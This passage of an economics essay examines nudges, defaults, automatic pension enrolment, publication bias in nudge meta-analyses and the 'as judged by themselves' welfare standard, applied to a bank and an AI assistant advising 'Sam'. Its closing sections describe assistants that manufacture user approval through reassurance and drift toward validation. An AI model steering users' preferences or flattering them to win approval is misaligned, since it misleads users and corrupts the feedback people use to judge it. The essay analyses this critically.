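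When the researchers registered the trial under an earlier title, *Incidence of an Emotional Tax*, they called this difference between people "helpful", since the labels made people with high self-control feel better and placed the emotional tax on those with low self-control. This makes some sense, because feeling bad about a large meal could stop people from ordering it. But if they order it anyway, they feel bad and get no benefit. The meals were imaginary and the study covered only short-term welfare, so it can't rule out that the labels change what people eat over months of real meals.

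*When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) went further and estimated each participant's error as well as their response. To show why it matters who responds, the paper gives an example with two kinds of shopper. Inattentive shoppers drink too much sugar and ignore warning labels. "Health nuts" already drink the right amount, but a warning makes them cut back too far. Average consumption falls, as the policymaker hoped, but nobody has made a better choice.

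The expected loss from a misjudgement grows roughly with the square of its size. A small error does little harm, because it changes only decisions that were nearly even. A larger one changes more decisions, and the worst of these do more harm. Suppose one shopper overvalues a sugary drink by $2 and another values it correctly, so their squared errors add up to 4. A label that lowers the first shopper's valuation by $1 reduces the sum to 1. If the label lowers the second shopper's valuation by $1 instead, the sum rises to 5, even though the average valuation falls by 50 cents in both cases.

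In their drinks experiment, 2,619 people recruited through Facebook advertisements chose between sugary drinks and similar sugar-free ones at various prices. They then chose again, most of them with labels on the screen and a control group without. About one in five received a 12-pack they had chosen. The researchers estimated how much each person overvalued sugary drinks by giving them a nutrition quiz and asking whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. The average overvaluation was $2.56 per 12-pack, to which the researchers added $1.22 for costs to the health system.

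The labels reduced what people would pay for a sugary 12-pack by 43 cents on average, only about 11% of the combined distortion. They also had smaller effects on people with larger estimated errors. The difference was greatest for graphic warnings, which affected people who said they "definitely" drank too much just over a third as much as everyone else. On average, participants said they would pay about $1 to avoid graphic warnings on their drinks, but about $2 to have a nutrition label.

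In a second experiment, 1,267 car owners valued hypothetical leases on cars that got 23 or 30 miles per gallon. Fuel-economy labels reduced what they would pay for the less efficient car by an average of $59 a year, about a third of the estimated distortion. But the effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of $174, and were not clearly larger for people with larger errors. If the labels had affected everyone equally, they would have produced a gain of $4.36 per car each year, but the uneven effects reduced that by $4.43, leaving a loss of 7 cents.

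Based on the researchers' rounded figures, the drink labels produced a gain of about 10 cents for each choice of a 12-pack when there was no tax on sugary drinks, but a loss of about 7 cents when a tax was already set at the best level. That tax already corrects the average error, so the labels only make the errors more uneven.

In the version published in 2025, Allcott and colleagues conclude only that labels "may decrease welfare". This caution is justified, because their estimate of which people make mistakes when choosing drinks depends on strong assumptions, and no participant actually leased a car. They also don't expect the exact figures to hold elsewhere. Still, the study is a good reason not to judge a label by its average effect alone.

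Allcott and colleagues also identify a problem for the definition of asymmetric paternalism. When a label reduces demand, it can change the price, which affects people who never needed the label. They assume that a tax on sugary drinks raises their price relative to sugar-free drinks by about 80% of the tax. At that rate, the labels would make a sugary 12-pack about 9 cents cheaper. Careful buyers would gain and sellers would lose.

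A nudge can make a market's outcome worse even if it improves some people's judgement and worsens nobody's. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the last ticket to a concert. It is worth $60 to Ana and $50 to Ben, but both overvalue it by $20, so Ana will bid up to $80 and Ben up to $70, and Ana gets the ticket. If a nudge corrects only Ana's error, she stops at $60 and Ben gets the ticket, although he will enjoy it less. Most purchases an assistant might arrange are not auctions, but wherever supply is limited, B has to reflect who ends up with the goods.

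### Asking only the people who err

The obvious remedy is to spare people who don't need help. In the instalment example, suppose that repeated questions cost a careful user $5, that the assistant can choose whom to ask, and that the administrative cost is 10 cents for each user it asks.

| Whom the assistant asks | Average gain per user |
|---|---|
| Everyone | $2.40 |
| Exactly the 30% who err | $5.97 |
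| 80% of those who err, 10% of the others | $4.42 |
| 40% of those who err, 10% of the others | $2.03 |
| 10% of those who err, 50% of the others | −$1.19 |

Perfect targeting more than doubles the gain, and fairly good targeting nearly doubles it. But an assistant that misses most of the mistakes does worse than one that asks everyone, even if it rarely bothers careful users. An assistant that mostly asks the wrong people does more harm than one that asks nobody.

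We can also use the break-even share to decide whether to ask a particular user. If a question costs a careful person 50 cents, it is worth asking anyone with more than about a 3% chance of erring. That usually means asking nearly everyone, and even perfect targeting would raise the gain only from $5.55 to $5.97. If the question costs $5, the threshold rises to about 20%, and it becomes much more valuable to predict well who will err.

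Such guesses can easily go wrong, as the drink labels did. People who often mention a budget may have already checked what they can afford, rather than being worried about overspending. An assistant that questioned only them could end up targeting people who are already careful, like the health nuts. Giving each person more relevant information doesn't necessarily help either. In the car experiment, one label showed fuel costs based on the participant's own mileage and petrol price, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish its effects from those of the standard labels.

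An assistant that considered only what people ask for on the day would also treat Sam and Kim alike. To question Sam but not Kim, it would need to know that Sam had planned to repay the card and Kim had not.

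## Why defaults work and how much they change

A bank or employer can set a default without distinguishing between individuals, because the same default applies to everyone. Whether we can say that people who keep the default chose the result depends on why they kept it. They may have put off the effort of changing it, taken it as advice, or felt that they would lose something by switching.

### Why people stay with a default

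Suppose Sam starts a job where new staff have to fill in a form to join the pension plan. The form takes an hour, which Sam values at $30, and belonging to the plan is worth $12 a month to Sam. That comes to $432 over three years, so the form is worth filling in. But Sam's β is 0.7. Putting the form off until next month makes the hour feel like a loss of $21 today instead of $30. That $9 difference outweighs the lost month of benefit, which feels like only $8.40. So Sam waits, and may keep waiting month after month, as with the card repayment.

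If δ is 1, a person puts off a task that costs c and brings g a month in benefits whenever (1 − β)c exceeds βg. Kim, who has no present bias, would fill in the form at once, because waiting a month would lower its perceived cost by less than a dollar but lose nearly $12.

Many people who don't join a plan at first join later, which fits this account. Among workers hired before automatic enrolment, about 25% were in the plan after one month and about 80% after 20 months, according to a chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*.

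Doing nothing can also be sensible. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which the trouble of changing a pension choice is as bad for a worker as losing $250. Many employers match what staff save, but let them keep the match only if they stay for some years, so a new employee who may soon leave has little reason to hurry. That worker has decided that the form isn't worth the trouble, whereas Sam wants to be in the plan and keeps failing to join. Automatic enrolment would get Sam into the plan, but the same habit of delay would keep Sam there even if the plan were a bad fit, so staying doesn't show that Sam approves of it.

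People may also read a default as a recommendation. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found signs of this at a large American company that had begun to enrol new staff in its retirement plan automatically and put their money in a preset fund. Employees hired before the change still had to sign up and pick their own funds. Among them, those who signed up after the change were more likely to pick the preset fund than those who had signed up before it. Delay can't explain this, since these employees had no default to stay in.

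Following advice is a reason for choosing something, so in that sense these employees chose freely. But the company may not have meant to advise them. An employer might select a cautious fund simply because nobody will complain about losses. The employees are then mistaken to treat the default as advice, and the problem is worse if whoever sets the default profits from it.

Finally, a default can serve as the point from which people count gains and losses. Suppose losses weigh twice as much as gains, and an employee is offered a pension plan. She values the take-home pay she would give up at $100 a month and the pension saving at $120. If she starts outside the plan, joining feels like losing $200 to gain $120, so she stays out. If she starts inside, leaving feels like losing $240 to gain $100, so she stays in. A colleague who values the saving at $250 ends up in the plan either way.

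This employee isn't lazy or misinformed, and she might firmly defend whichever option she ended up with. Her choice is hard to call unfree, but it doesn't show which option she prefers independently of the default. Neither a simpler form nor a notice that the default isn't advice would change her mind.

In 2019 Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, enough to put the average person in the group with the default ahead of about 75% of the group without it. Effects were larger where people seemed to take the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. These two causes often work together with a third, the effort of switching, and few field studies can separate them.

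### What automatic enrolment does to saving

At the company Madrian and Shea studied, 49% of employees hired in the year before automatic enrolment took part in the pension plan, compared with 86% of those hired after it began. Under automatic enrolment, the company put 3% of pay into a preset fund unless employees chose otherwise. A substantial share kept both defaults, a combination few earlier employees had picked.

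The default therefore brought in people who would not have saved and held back some who would have saved more. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011), Madrian and Shea report simulations from an earlier draft in which automatic enrolment could lead to lower total savings after only a few years than a plan people have to join themselves. Choi, Laibson and colleagues found a similar pattern at three large firms in *For Better or For Worse*, where participation exceeded 85% but savers tended to stay near a low default savings rate.

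Employers can raise the default rate, but they have less control over what happens when people change jobs. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi and colleagues studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the saving rate, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant share of pay that would have produced the same retirement money if saved throughout the job, assuming a 5% annual return. The average difference between the two groups shows the long-run effect if people behave the same way in later jobs with similar plans.

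| How the researchers calculated the extra saving, as a share of pay | Automatic enrolment | Yearly increases added to existing automatic enrolment | Both introduced together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting from the first year of employment | 2.20% | 0.82% | 3.12% |
| Using five years of contributions | 1.84% | 0.66% | 2.41% |
| Also subtracting employer money that leavers forfeit | 1.48% | 0.60% | 1.84% |
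| Also subtracting withdrawals | 0.62% | 0.23% | 0.81% |

For someone earning $40,000, the estimated effect of automatic enrolment on saving falls from $880 a year to $248. This is partly because employees who had to sign up themselves raised their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically. Withdrawals reduce the effect further. On average, people took out 42% of their balance in cash when they left a firm. Nearly all balances under $1,000 were cashed out, partly because employers could close such accounts without the employee's consent. Automatic enrolment creates many of these small accounts.

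At one firm, automatic enrolment raised the share of staff contributing in their fourth month by 72 percentage points. In the long run, it raised contributions by only 0.17% of pay, because the default rate was 2% and about four in five employees left within five years. At another firm, where the default was 5%, the increase was just 0.08% of pay, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Staff there were already inclined to save, and the default seems to have lowered the contributions of some who would have saved more.

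These results are a strong reason not to judge a default by how many people it enrols, but they don't make automatic enrolment useless. The 0.62% gain equals 19% of what comparable employees saved without it, which is a lot for a change in paperwork. An earlier study, *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment* (Beshears, Choi and Laibson, 2018), found a similar effect. Eight years after people were hired, automatic enrolment had added 4% to 5% of first-year pay to their retirement balances, or roughly 0.5% to 0.6% for each year.

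Choi and colleagues warn that a sample larger than their nine firms could give quite different figures. They also do not try to measure whether people were better off. Someone who has just lost a job may have good reason to withdraw savings, but other withdrawals may repeat the original problem of saving too little. They cite a model, by some of the same economists, in which present bias makes automatic enrolment raise saving at first and then makes people spend the money once they can reach it.

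Extra pension saving may come with extra borrowing. In one large study, new unsecured debt offset about 20% of the pension savings that automatic enrolment created, although the people enrolled were less likely to get into financial distress. For someone who pays 24% interest on a credit card, paying off the card could be a better use of the next dollar than even a good pension plan.

People also revise their choices more often than accounts of default effects tend to assume. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, about half of the employees still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month. A default may therefore determine what people do in the first months of a job but not over a career.

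### Save More Tomorrow

Thaler and Benartzi (2004) tested *Save More Tomorrow*, a scheme in which employees commit part of their future pay rises to saving. Present bias gives the sacrifice no special weight when people sign up, because it lies in the future. The extra saving comes out of a rise, so take-home pay doesn't fall and employees needn't feel a loss. Contributions then go up with each rise unless the employee stops them, which means procrastination keeps people saving.

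At the first company to try Save More Tomorrow, a financial adviser recommended that most staff save more immediately. He offered the scheme to those who said they couldn't, and 78% of them joined. Of those who joined, 80% were still in the scheme after the fourth pay rise, and their average saving rate had risen from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months.

Thaler and Benartzi did not assign people to the scheme at random, so the rise of 10 percentage points doesn't measure the scheme's effect. Some of those employees would have saved more anyway. Choi and colleagues studied firms that made yearly increases the default and found that most of the increases would have happened without the policy.

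Researchers also disagree about how many people accept such increases. Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler reported that about 25% of employees accepted them when they had to ask, and about 85% when the increases were the default. Choi and colleagues found that in 21 plans, only 43% of employees had an increase on the first scheduled date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. The earlier researchers had mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due, whereas Choi and colleagues counted increases that took place. Records from the investment company Vanguard put acceptance at 60% to 63%. At those rates, adding yearly increases at the firms in the table would have raised saving by up to 0.87% of pay instead of 0.23%.

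The staff who signed up for Save More Tomorrow stuck with it better than most of the employees who got increases by default. This comparison is only suggestive, because the firms and measures differ and the staff who signed up had talked to an adviser. Still, it would make sense if people kept more firmly to a plan they had agreed to than to one they were enrolled in by default.

### Do other nudges work as well?

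Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 440 effect sizes from over 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average nudged person would score higher on the measured outcome than about 67% of people who weren't nudged. Changes to the structure of a choice, including defaults, had larger effects than providing information or reminders.

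The average depends on which studies get published. If ten small teams test a useless reminder, one may find an effect by luck, and a journal is more likely to publish that result than the other nine. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this publication bias and calculated that, if it was severe, correcting for it could lower their average to 0.08.

Later that year, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined several statistical models of how results go missing, based on signs such as small studies reporting the biggest effects or results bunching just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their corrected average was 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. At 0.04, the average nudged person is ahead of about 52% of people who weren't nudged, compared with 50% if nudging had no effect.

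The paper's title overstates its result. Effects varied greatly, so an average near zero can include nudges that work well and others that do nothing. Correcting for unpublished studies also requires assumptions. Small trials may report bigger effects because journals reject those that find smaller ones, or because researchers can deliver a more intensive treatment to fewer people. For changes to the structure of a choice, the corrected estimate was 0.12, with a range of 0 to 0.43, so it is unclear whether the average intervention of that kind works.

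In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) dealt with missing studies better by obtaining all the trials run by two large American nudge units, teams that test behavioural ideas for government. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the unit wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. According to Choi and colleagues' summary, publication bias explains 60% to 70% of the gap.

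An effect of 1.4 points can be worth having if a letter costs almost nothing and goes to a million people. Still, the result weakens the case for nudges, mainly those that use letters, emails and redesigned forms. The comparison left out nudges that change a default, so it is not evidence for or against the claims made for automatic enrolment.

The better evidence for defaults comes from pension studies with payroll records on thousands of people. A jump in participation from 49% to 86% is too large to dismiss as luck, and researchers have found large jumps at other firms. A default should also work better than a reminder. To benefit from a reminder, Sam has to read it, agree with it and act before forgetting it, and Sam's tendency to delay makes each step less likely. A default takes effect without these steps, and the same tendency makes Sam likely to stay with it.

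But that advantage applies only to what the default controls. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which Guttman-Kenney and others gave less prominence to credit card customers' option of automatically paying only the minimum each month. Customers' debts did not fall, because their other responses cancelled out the benefit. In another study they cite, reminders to pay a credit card bill led to more overdraft fees on people's current accounts. An evaluation of a default for Sam's refund should therefore include Sam's total debt some months later, as well as where the refund went.

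### When to require a choice instead

An employer can also set no default and require an answer. Carroll and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a company that had required new staff to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan. When it moved to enrolment by telephone, it dropped the requirement, and staff who did nothing stayed out. Three months after starting work, 69% of staff hired under the requirement were in the plan, compared with 41% of those hired after it ended. Staff under the telephone system took about three years to reach a similar pattern of saving. The company did not assign people at random, but a gap of 28 percentage points is hard to attribute to differences between one year's recruits and the next.

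A deadline works by removing the option of waiting, even though Sam is as present-biased as before. If Sam has to fill in the pension form today or lose the chance, Sam compares $30 of trouble with $432 of benefits, which feel like 0.7 × $432, or about $302, and fills it in.

Carroll and colleagues also modelled which arrangement is best. In their model, requiring a choice is better when people tend to delay and differ widely in what suits them, while a default is better when most people need much the same thing or understand the subject too poorly to choose well. They assumed that people change their contribution rate at most once at a given firm. Many change it more often, so a poor default may do less lasting harm than the model implies.

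A rough calculation shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a bad outcome costs a person $20 and answering a question costs $1 in time and attention. If a default suits 90% of people and half of the others opt out, 5% end up with the wrong thing, at an average cost of $1 per person. Asking everyone costs $1 per person plus the cost of any wrong answers, so the default is at least as good. If the default suits only 60%, then 20% end up with the wrong thing and the average cost is $4. Asking is then better, unless more than 15% of people would answer wrongly.

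Requiring people to choose may also leave them with less attention for other tasks. Choi and colleagues mention a laboratory experiment by Altmann and others, which suggests that good defaults preserve that attention. That is a reason to reserve required choices for decisions where people differ and much is at stake. Letting an AI agent choose would also spare people's attention, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that such agents are even more susceptible to choice architecture than people.

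Asking people to choose is also safer when the party that would set the default has an interest in the result. People who take a default as advice trust its source, and a lender that makes borrowing the default for its own profit abuses that trust. The answer to a fairly worded question depends less on the lender's motives, though the lender can still influence it by how it orders and describes the options.

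Requiring people to choose does not remove present bias, so the timing of the choice matters. The bank will help Sam if it asks a month before the refund arrives and holds Sam to the answer, but not if it asks on the day the refund arrives.

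## Who judges whether the person is better off

If a bank asks Sam about the refund a month before it arrives and then holds Sam to the answer, it puts Sam's earlier judgement above the later one. The bank needs a reason to trust the earlier judgement more. Thaler and Sunstein want planners to serve people's own goals, so their standard is that steering should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". This doesn't settle which judgement the bank should follow, because Sam judges the refund differently at different times.

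Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, adds that the ultimate aim is welfare, and that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect test of it. The economist Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replies that this could let an expert overrule anyone whose judgement seemed mistaken. He would rather require choice architects to follow each person's judgement even when the architects disagree.

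### Before, after, or without mistakes

The standard could refer to what people wanted before anyone steered them. One of Sunstein's examples is Edna, a professor who thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but hasn't got around to it. The university starts enrolling staff automatically, and Edna is very glad. This reading is ambiguous in Sam's case, because Sam wanted to repay the card a month before the refund but wants to spend the money a minute before the bank's default takes effect.

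It could also refer to what people endorse afterwards. Sunstein imagines Jonathan, who liked talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings stopped him. Now he can't see why anyone would do it. Sam might be glad of either outcome, relieved to owe less or happy to have taken a trip. Sam's answer may also depend on when someone asks. Sam may be delighted on the last day of the trip, but a year later, with $1,240 to pay, Sam may wish the money had gone to the card.

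On a third reading, the standard is what people would choose with full information and no bias. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Without present bias, Sam would repay. But if Sam's employer is about to cut jobs and Sam doesn't know it, a fully informed Sam might keep the $1,000 in cash for rent, an option the real Sam never considered.

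| Reading | What is best for Sam? |
|---|---|
| What Sam wanted a month before | Repaying |
| What Sam wanted just before the default took effect | Spending |
| What Sam endorses after repaying | Probably repaying |
| What Sam endorses after spending | Perhaps spending, depending on when someone asks |
| What Sam would choose without present bias | Repaying |
| What Sam would choose without present bias and knowing about the job cuts | Perhaps keeping the cash |

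Sunstein thinks most cases are easier than this. He says the standard works well when people have clear preferences beforehand, as Edna does, and when they know they have a self-control problem and welcome help with it. He admits that it doesn't settle cases where people would be content with more than one result. His example is Mary, whose employer could enroll her in a cheap health plan with limited coverage or an expensive one with better coverage. She prefers whichever plan she gets and has no interest in switching.

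In such cases, Sunstein says, the standard still rules out anything people would dislike, but the architect has to choose among the remaining options, either by studying welfare directly or by looking at what informed people select when they choose actively. The second method is practical in Mary's case because an employer can see which plans its better-informed staff pick. But staff who study the plans closely may do so because they are ill, and the plans that suit them may not suit her.

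### Is there an unbiased Sam to consult?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that the third reading depends on a false picture of the mind. Purifying someone's preferences means working out what they would have chosen if they had made no mistakes. A planner can use the result only if mistake-free choices don't depend on the arrangement of the options. If they do, she still can't tell which arrangement is better for the person. Infante and colleagues say that behavioural economists assume this independence without defending it.

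They test the assumption on two imaginary customers of Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria. Joe takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front of the display. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, but with perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he may still be unable to tell which is better overall, because there may be no correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If there isn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. His choices then depend on the display just as Joe's do, and the cafeteria director can't use them to decide where to put the cake.

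Infante and colleagues conclude that the usual approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology explains the shell's errors, but nobody explains how the agent inside reasons so well or why its preferences should be complete.

An experiment they discuss shows how hard it can be to identify the mistake. Students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

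They accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, someone who picks a more expensive tariff by misreading it has made a mistake. If Sam thinks the card charges 2.4% interest instead of 24%, we can correct Sam without any theory of an inner agent. It is less obvious that we can correct Sam's β, because economists use β to describe a pattern in people's choices, and Sam may not have done any calculation in which 0.7 was a mistake. Infante and colleagues make a similar point about choices between gambles. A formula may predict what people choose without describing how they reason, so a departure from the formula need not be an error in reasoning.

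Sunstein replies that it is often reasonable to think people have preferences that ignorance or bias keeps them from satisfying. Many standard nudges, he says, affect people who are biased or uninformed and leave others alone, so researchers can use them to tell the two groups apart. He also accepts that some nudges work on people who make no mistakes. In his example, Gretchen knows she eats high-calorie lunches and likes them. When her employer rearranges the cafeteria, she switches to salad and likes that too. He considers her approval relevant but grants that it may not be entirely comforting, recalling the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

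In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends purification without an inner agent. He relies on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how the person reasons). This avoids the implausible psychology, but it may not help Sam's bank, because Sam's plan to repay conflicts with the wish to spend, and giving up either one would resolve the conflict.

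### Judging welfare from choices alone

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare from choices without first assuming hidden preferences. As Infante and colleagues explain it, Bernheim and Rangel separate the things people choose between from the "ancillary conditions" of the choice, which are features, such as the position of the food, that may affect what people choose but that the planner regards as irrelevant to their welfare. If someone prefers fruit to cake under all conditions, fruit is better for that person. If the preference changes with the conditions, the planner has to accept that it is ambiguous which is better.

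For Sam, the date of the decision is an ancillary condition. Sam repays when choosing a month ahead and spends when choosing on the day, so the planner can't rank the two options. Kim spends in both cases, so spending is better for Kim. With a β of 0.7, Sam would repay on both dates only if doing so avoided owing more than about $1,429 in a year (1,000 ÷ 0.7), which requires an interest rate above about 43%. At any lower positive rate, including the card's 24%, Sam's choices conflict.

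Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding suspect choices, which people make when something impairs their ability to take in information or do what they want. If Sam was drunk or had misread the interest rate, we can ignore the choice to spend. But if Sam was sober, well informed and keen to spend, we could discard that choice only by assuming that Sam really wanted to repay, which is what we were trying to find out.

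### Does Sam regard the lapse as a mistake?

Sam could settle this by admitting to a lack of self-control. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, thinks the standard makes sense in such cases. In his example from *Nudge*, Thaler removed a bowl of cashew nuts before dinner because his guests were spoiling their appetites. They could have gone to the kitchen for the nuts, but they thanked him instead.

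Sugden doubts that many people see their habits this way. He imagines Jane, who is seriously overweight and usually chooses cake although she knows what dieticians advise. Asked why in a questionnaire, she could say that she always resolves not to have cake and then can't resist. But she could also say that she enjoys rich food and has no wish to live to a great age, that she will eat better in a few years, or that her fat grandparents lived long lives. Or she could admit that she breaks her resolutions but say that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about them. If she calmly approves of her tendency to break them, we can't say that eating the cake goes against her judgement, though an observer may suspect that she is making excuses.

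Sam could give the same answer about the refund. Sam can plan to repay the card without thinking that every departure from the plan is a failure. Some of Jane's other answers rest on doubtful beliefs, and correcting those may help her, but a planner who overrules her because of them is relying on the planner's judgement. Sugden objects that Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges as if people would admit their errors, then apply the defence to many people who wouldn't.

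Sunstein asked about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, whether they had any issue of self-control. Of these, 55% somewhat agreed that they did and 15% strongly agreed. In his reply, Sugden objects that the question covers any problem, however small, in any part of life. It also opens by telling respondents that many people believe they have such an issue, which he calls a classic nudge.

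He would rather look at how many people use tools that restrict their own choices. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that locked them out of their accounts for a while, and they used it about 3,000 times a week. That is about 0.1% of users a week, or at most 6% a year if nobody used it twice. But this test probably misses naive gamblers, who expect to stop tomorrow and so see no reason to lock themselves out. We also don't know how many users gambled more than they wanted to. Neither figure shows whether Sam would call spending the refund a mistake.

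### What a planner would need to know

Even if Sam would call it a mistake, the bank might not know that. In *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking*, a chapter of their *Escaping Paternalism*, the economists Rizzo and Whitman (2019) compare paternalists to socialist central planners. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that such planners could never gather the scattered local knowledge that buyers and sellers act on. Rizzo and Whitman list seven kinds of knowledge that paternalists need and typically lack.

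| Kind of knowledge | What Sam's bank would have to find out |
|---|---|
| True preferences | Whether a trip matters more to Sam than a smaller debt |
| Extent of the bias | How far Sam undervalues next year's savings |
| People's own remedies, alone or in small groups | Whether Sam has already asked a friend for help with the debt |
| Effects on self-control over time | Whether Sam will stop making plans if the bank takes over |
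| Counteracting behaviour | Whether Sam will use the card to borrow the money again |
| Interactions between biases | Whether Sam's exaggerated fear of debt already offsets the present bias |
| Differences between people | Which customers are like Sam and which are like Kim |

The size of the bias matters because a remedy of the wrong strength can cause a new mistake. Suppose a warning makes next year's savings feel 43% larger, which exactly offsets a β of 0.7. Someone with the average β for money, 0.938, will then value those savings at about 1.34 times what they are worth. If the $1,000 could instead buy this person a car repair worth $1,400 to them, the repair is the better choice. But after the warning, saving $1,240 on the card feels like saving about $1,660, so they repay the card and end up $160 worse off.

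Help can also replace people's own efforts. *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), an earlier article by Rizzo and Whitman, distinguishes outside correction that replaces a person's own from a general decline in self-control. The bank might see the successful repayment but not the habit Sam had lost. Letting Sam make the mistake may even be useful. In a passage reproduced in *Boosts*, a commentary on their book, Rizzo and Whitman treat experimenting, discovering one's preferences and learning from mistakes as important parts of rationality.

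In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, Rizzo and Whitman quote Sunstein's 2021 answer that a choice architect "might have more information than choosers do" and might avoid their biases. He emphasises "might" because planners can imagine biases that don't exist, have bad incentives, give in to organised groups or be biased themselves. He still thinks a corrective response is possible.

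This shows that some planners may be able to overcome Hayek's problem, but not that any particular planner has. How much a planner needs to know depends on the case. Sunstein also describes Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets. Luke's doctor can send him reminders without estimating anything like a β, while a bank that redirects everyone's refund needs to know much more.

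### What an assistant could find out

An assistant could ask Sam about several items in the table, such as whether Sam still wants to repay the card, whether anything has changed since last month, and whether there is already an arrangement with a friend. If Sam lets it remember the answers, it could compare Sam's plans with what Sam does over several months and check whether the debt fell. A bank with a single default for all its customers can't adjust to each of them like this.

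But asking may influence the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a theoretical paper on how AI systems change what people want, reviews evidence that people often form preferences when asked about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. An assistant that asks whether Sam wants to stick to the plan may get a different answer from one that asks whether Sam would enjoy a break.

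Bringing up Sam's plan has the same difficulty. Sam may have said in March that the debt had to go, and in April that a holiday was long overdue. If the assistant repeats only one of these statements, it steers Sam, even though the words are Sam's own. It could mention both, or ask the question in two ways at different times. If Sam gives the same answer both times, that is better evidence of what Sam wants. If the answers differ, Bernheim and Rangel's method can't resolve the conflict, and the assistant should tell Sam about it instead of claiming to know what Sam "really" wants.

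Sometimes the assistant will still have to act. Infante and colleagues accept that a professional who decides for a client may have to tidy up the client's inconsistent preferences to get a usable answer. They call this regularisation, and object to it only if someone claims to have discovered preferences that were there all along. An assistant could say that it is following last month's plan because Sam left no other instructions, and let Sam change that.

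Sam could also decide in advance how much the assistant should push back. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want developers to offer an optional mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks a problem through with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. The assistant would have to justify its objections, and users could overrule it. Unlike a customer whose bank set a default, a Sam who chose the coach last month has agreed to be challenged about the refund. But if Sam can switch to the concierge on the day the money arrives, we again have to decide whether to follow Sam's earlier choice or the later one.

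### When the assistant produces the approval

Checking back later seems to be an assistant's greatest advantage over a bank, but the assistant may have been talking to Sam in the meantime, and those conversations can affect whether Sam approves. If it encouraged the trip, it may keep telling Sam that the trip was well deserved. Mary likes whichever health plan she gets without anyone persuading her, whereas an assistant can keep giving a user reasons to be content.

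We can calculate how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose half of an assistant's recommendations are good for the user. Later, 90% of the people who followed a good recommendation say they are glad they did, compared with 30% of those who followed a bad one. If Sam is glad, the chance that his recommendation was good rises from 50% to 75%. Now suppose the assistant's reassurance makes 85% of the badly advised people glad as well. If Sam is glad, the chance then rises only to about 51%, even though the assistant can report that nearly nine in ten of its users are satisfied.

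Anderson and colleagues give some reason to take this seriously. They argue that training on people's immediate approval pushes assistants towards agreement and validation. They also cite research in which people readily followed personal advice from assistants, but their well-being did not improve. This suggests that willingness to follow advice is a poor measure of its value, though it doesn't show that assistants changed what those people wanted.

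Kanwal and Tran include later approval among their conditions for a well-designed assistant. They represent a person's preferences at time t as θ(t), and limit how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole course of events when judging it by their final preferences, θ(T). The assistant could meet this condition by changing Sam's preferences, so they also limit its influence. For each period, they measure the distance between the preferences expected with the assistant and those expected under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. They cap both the distance in any one period and the total across all periods.

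Suppose we could score from 0 to 10 how much Sam minds being in debt. Without the assistant the score would stay at 6, but with it the score is 5 in the first month and 4 in each of the next two. The differences between the two scores are 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 5. A cap of 4 on the total would rule this out, even if Sam ended up perfectly happy to owe money. They also require that the assistant not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, so it couldn't win Sam's approval by playing down the interest rate.

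Nobody can observe such a score directly. Kanwal and Tran would estimate preferences from what people do and say, which the assistant also influences. They have not tested the scheme. The cap would also limit changes that Sam might welcome, such as learning to care about a budget. Kanwal and Tran accept that minimal intervention is the wrong baseline when someone's existing preferences involve addiction, and that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor. Choosing a baseline therefore requires a view about which changes are good for people, and the as-judged-by-themselves standard was supposed to make such a view unnecessary.

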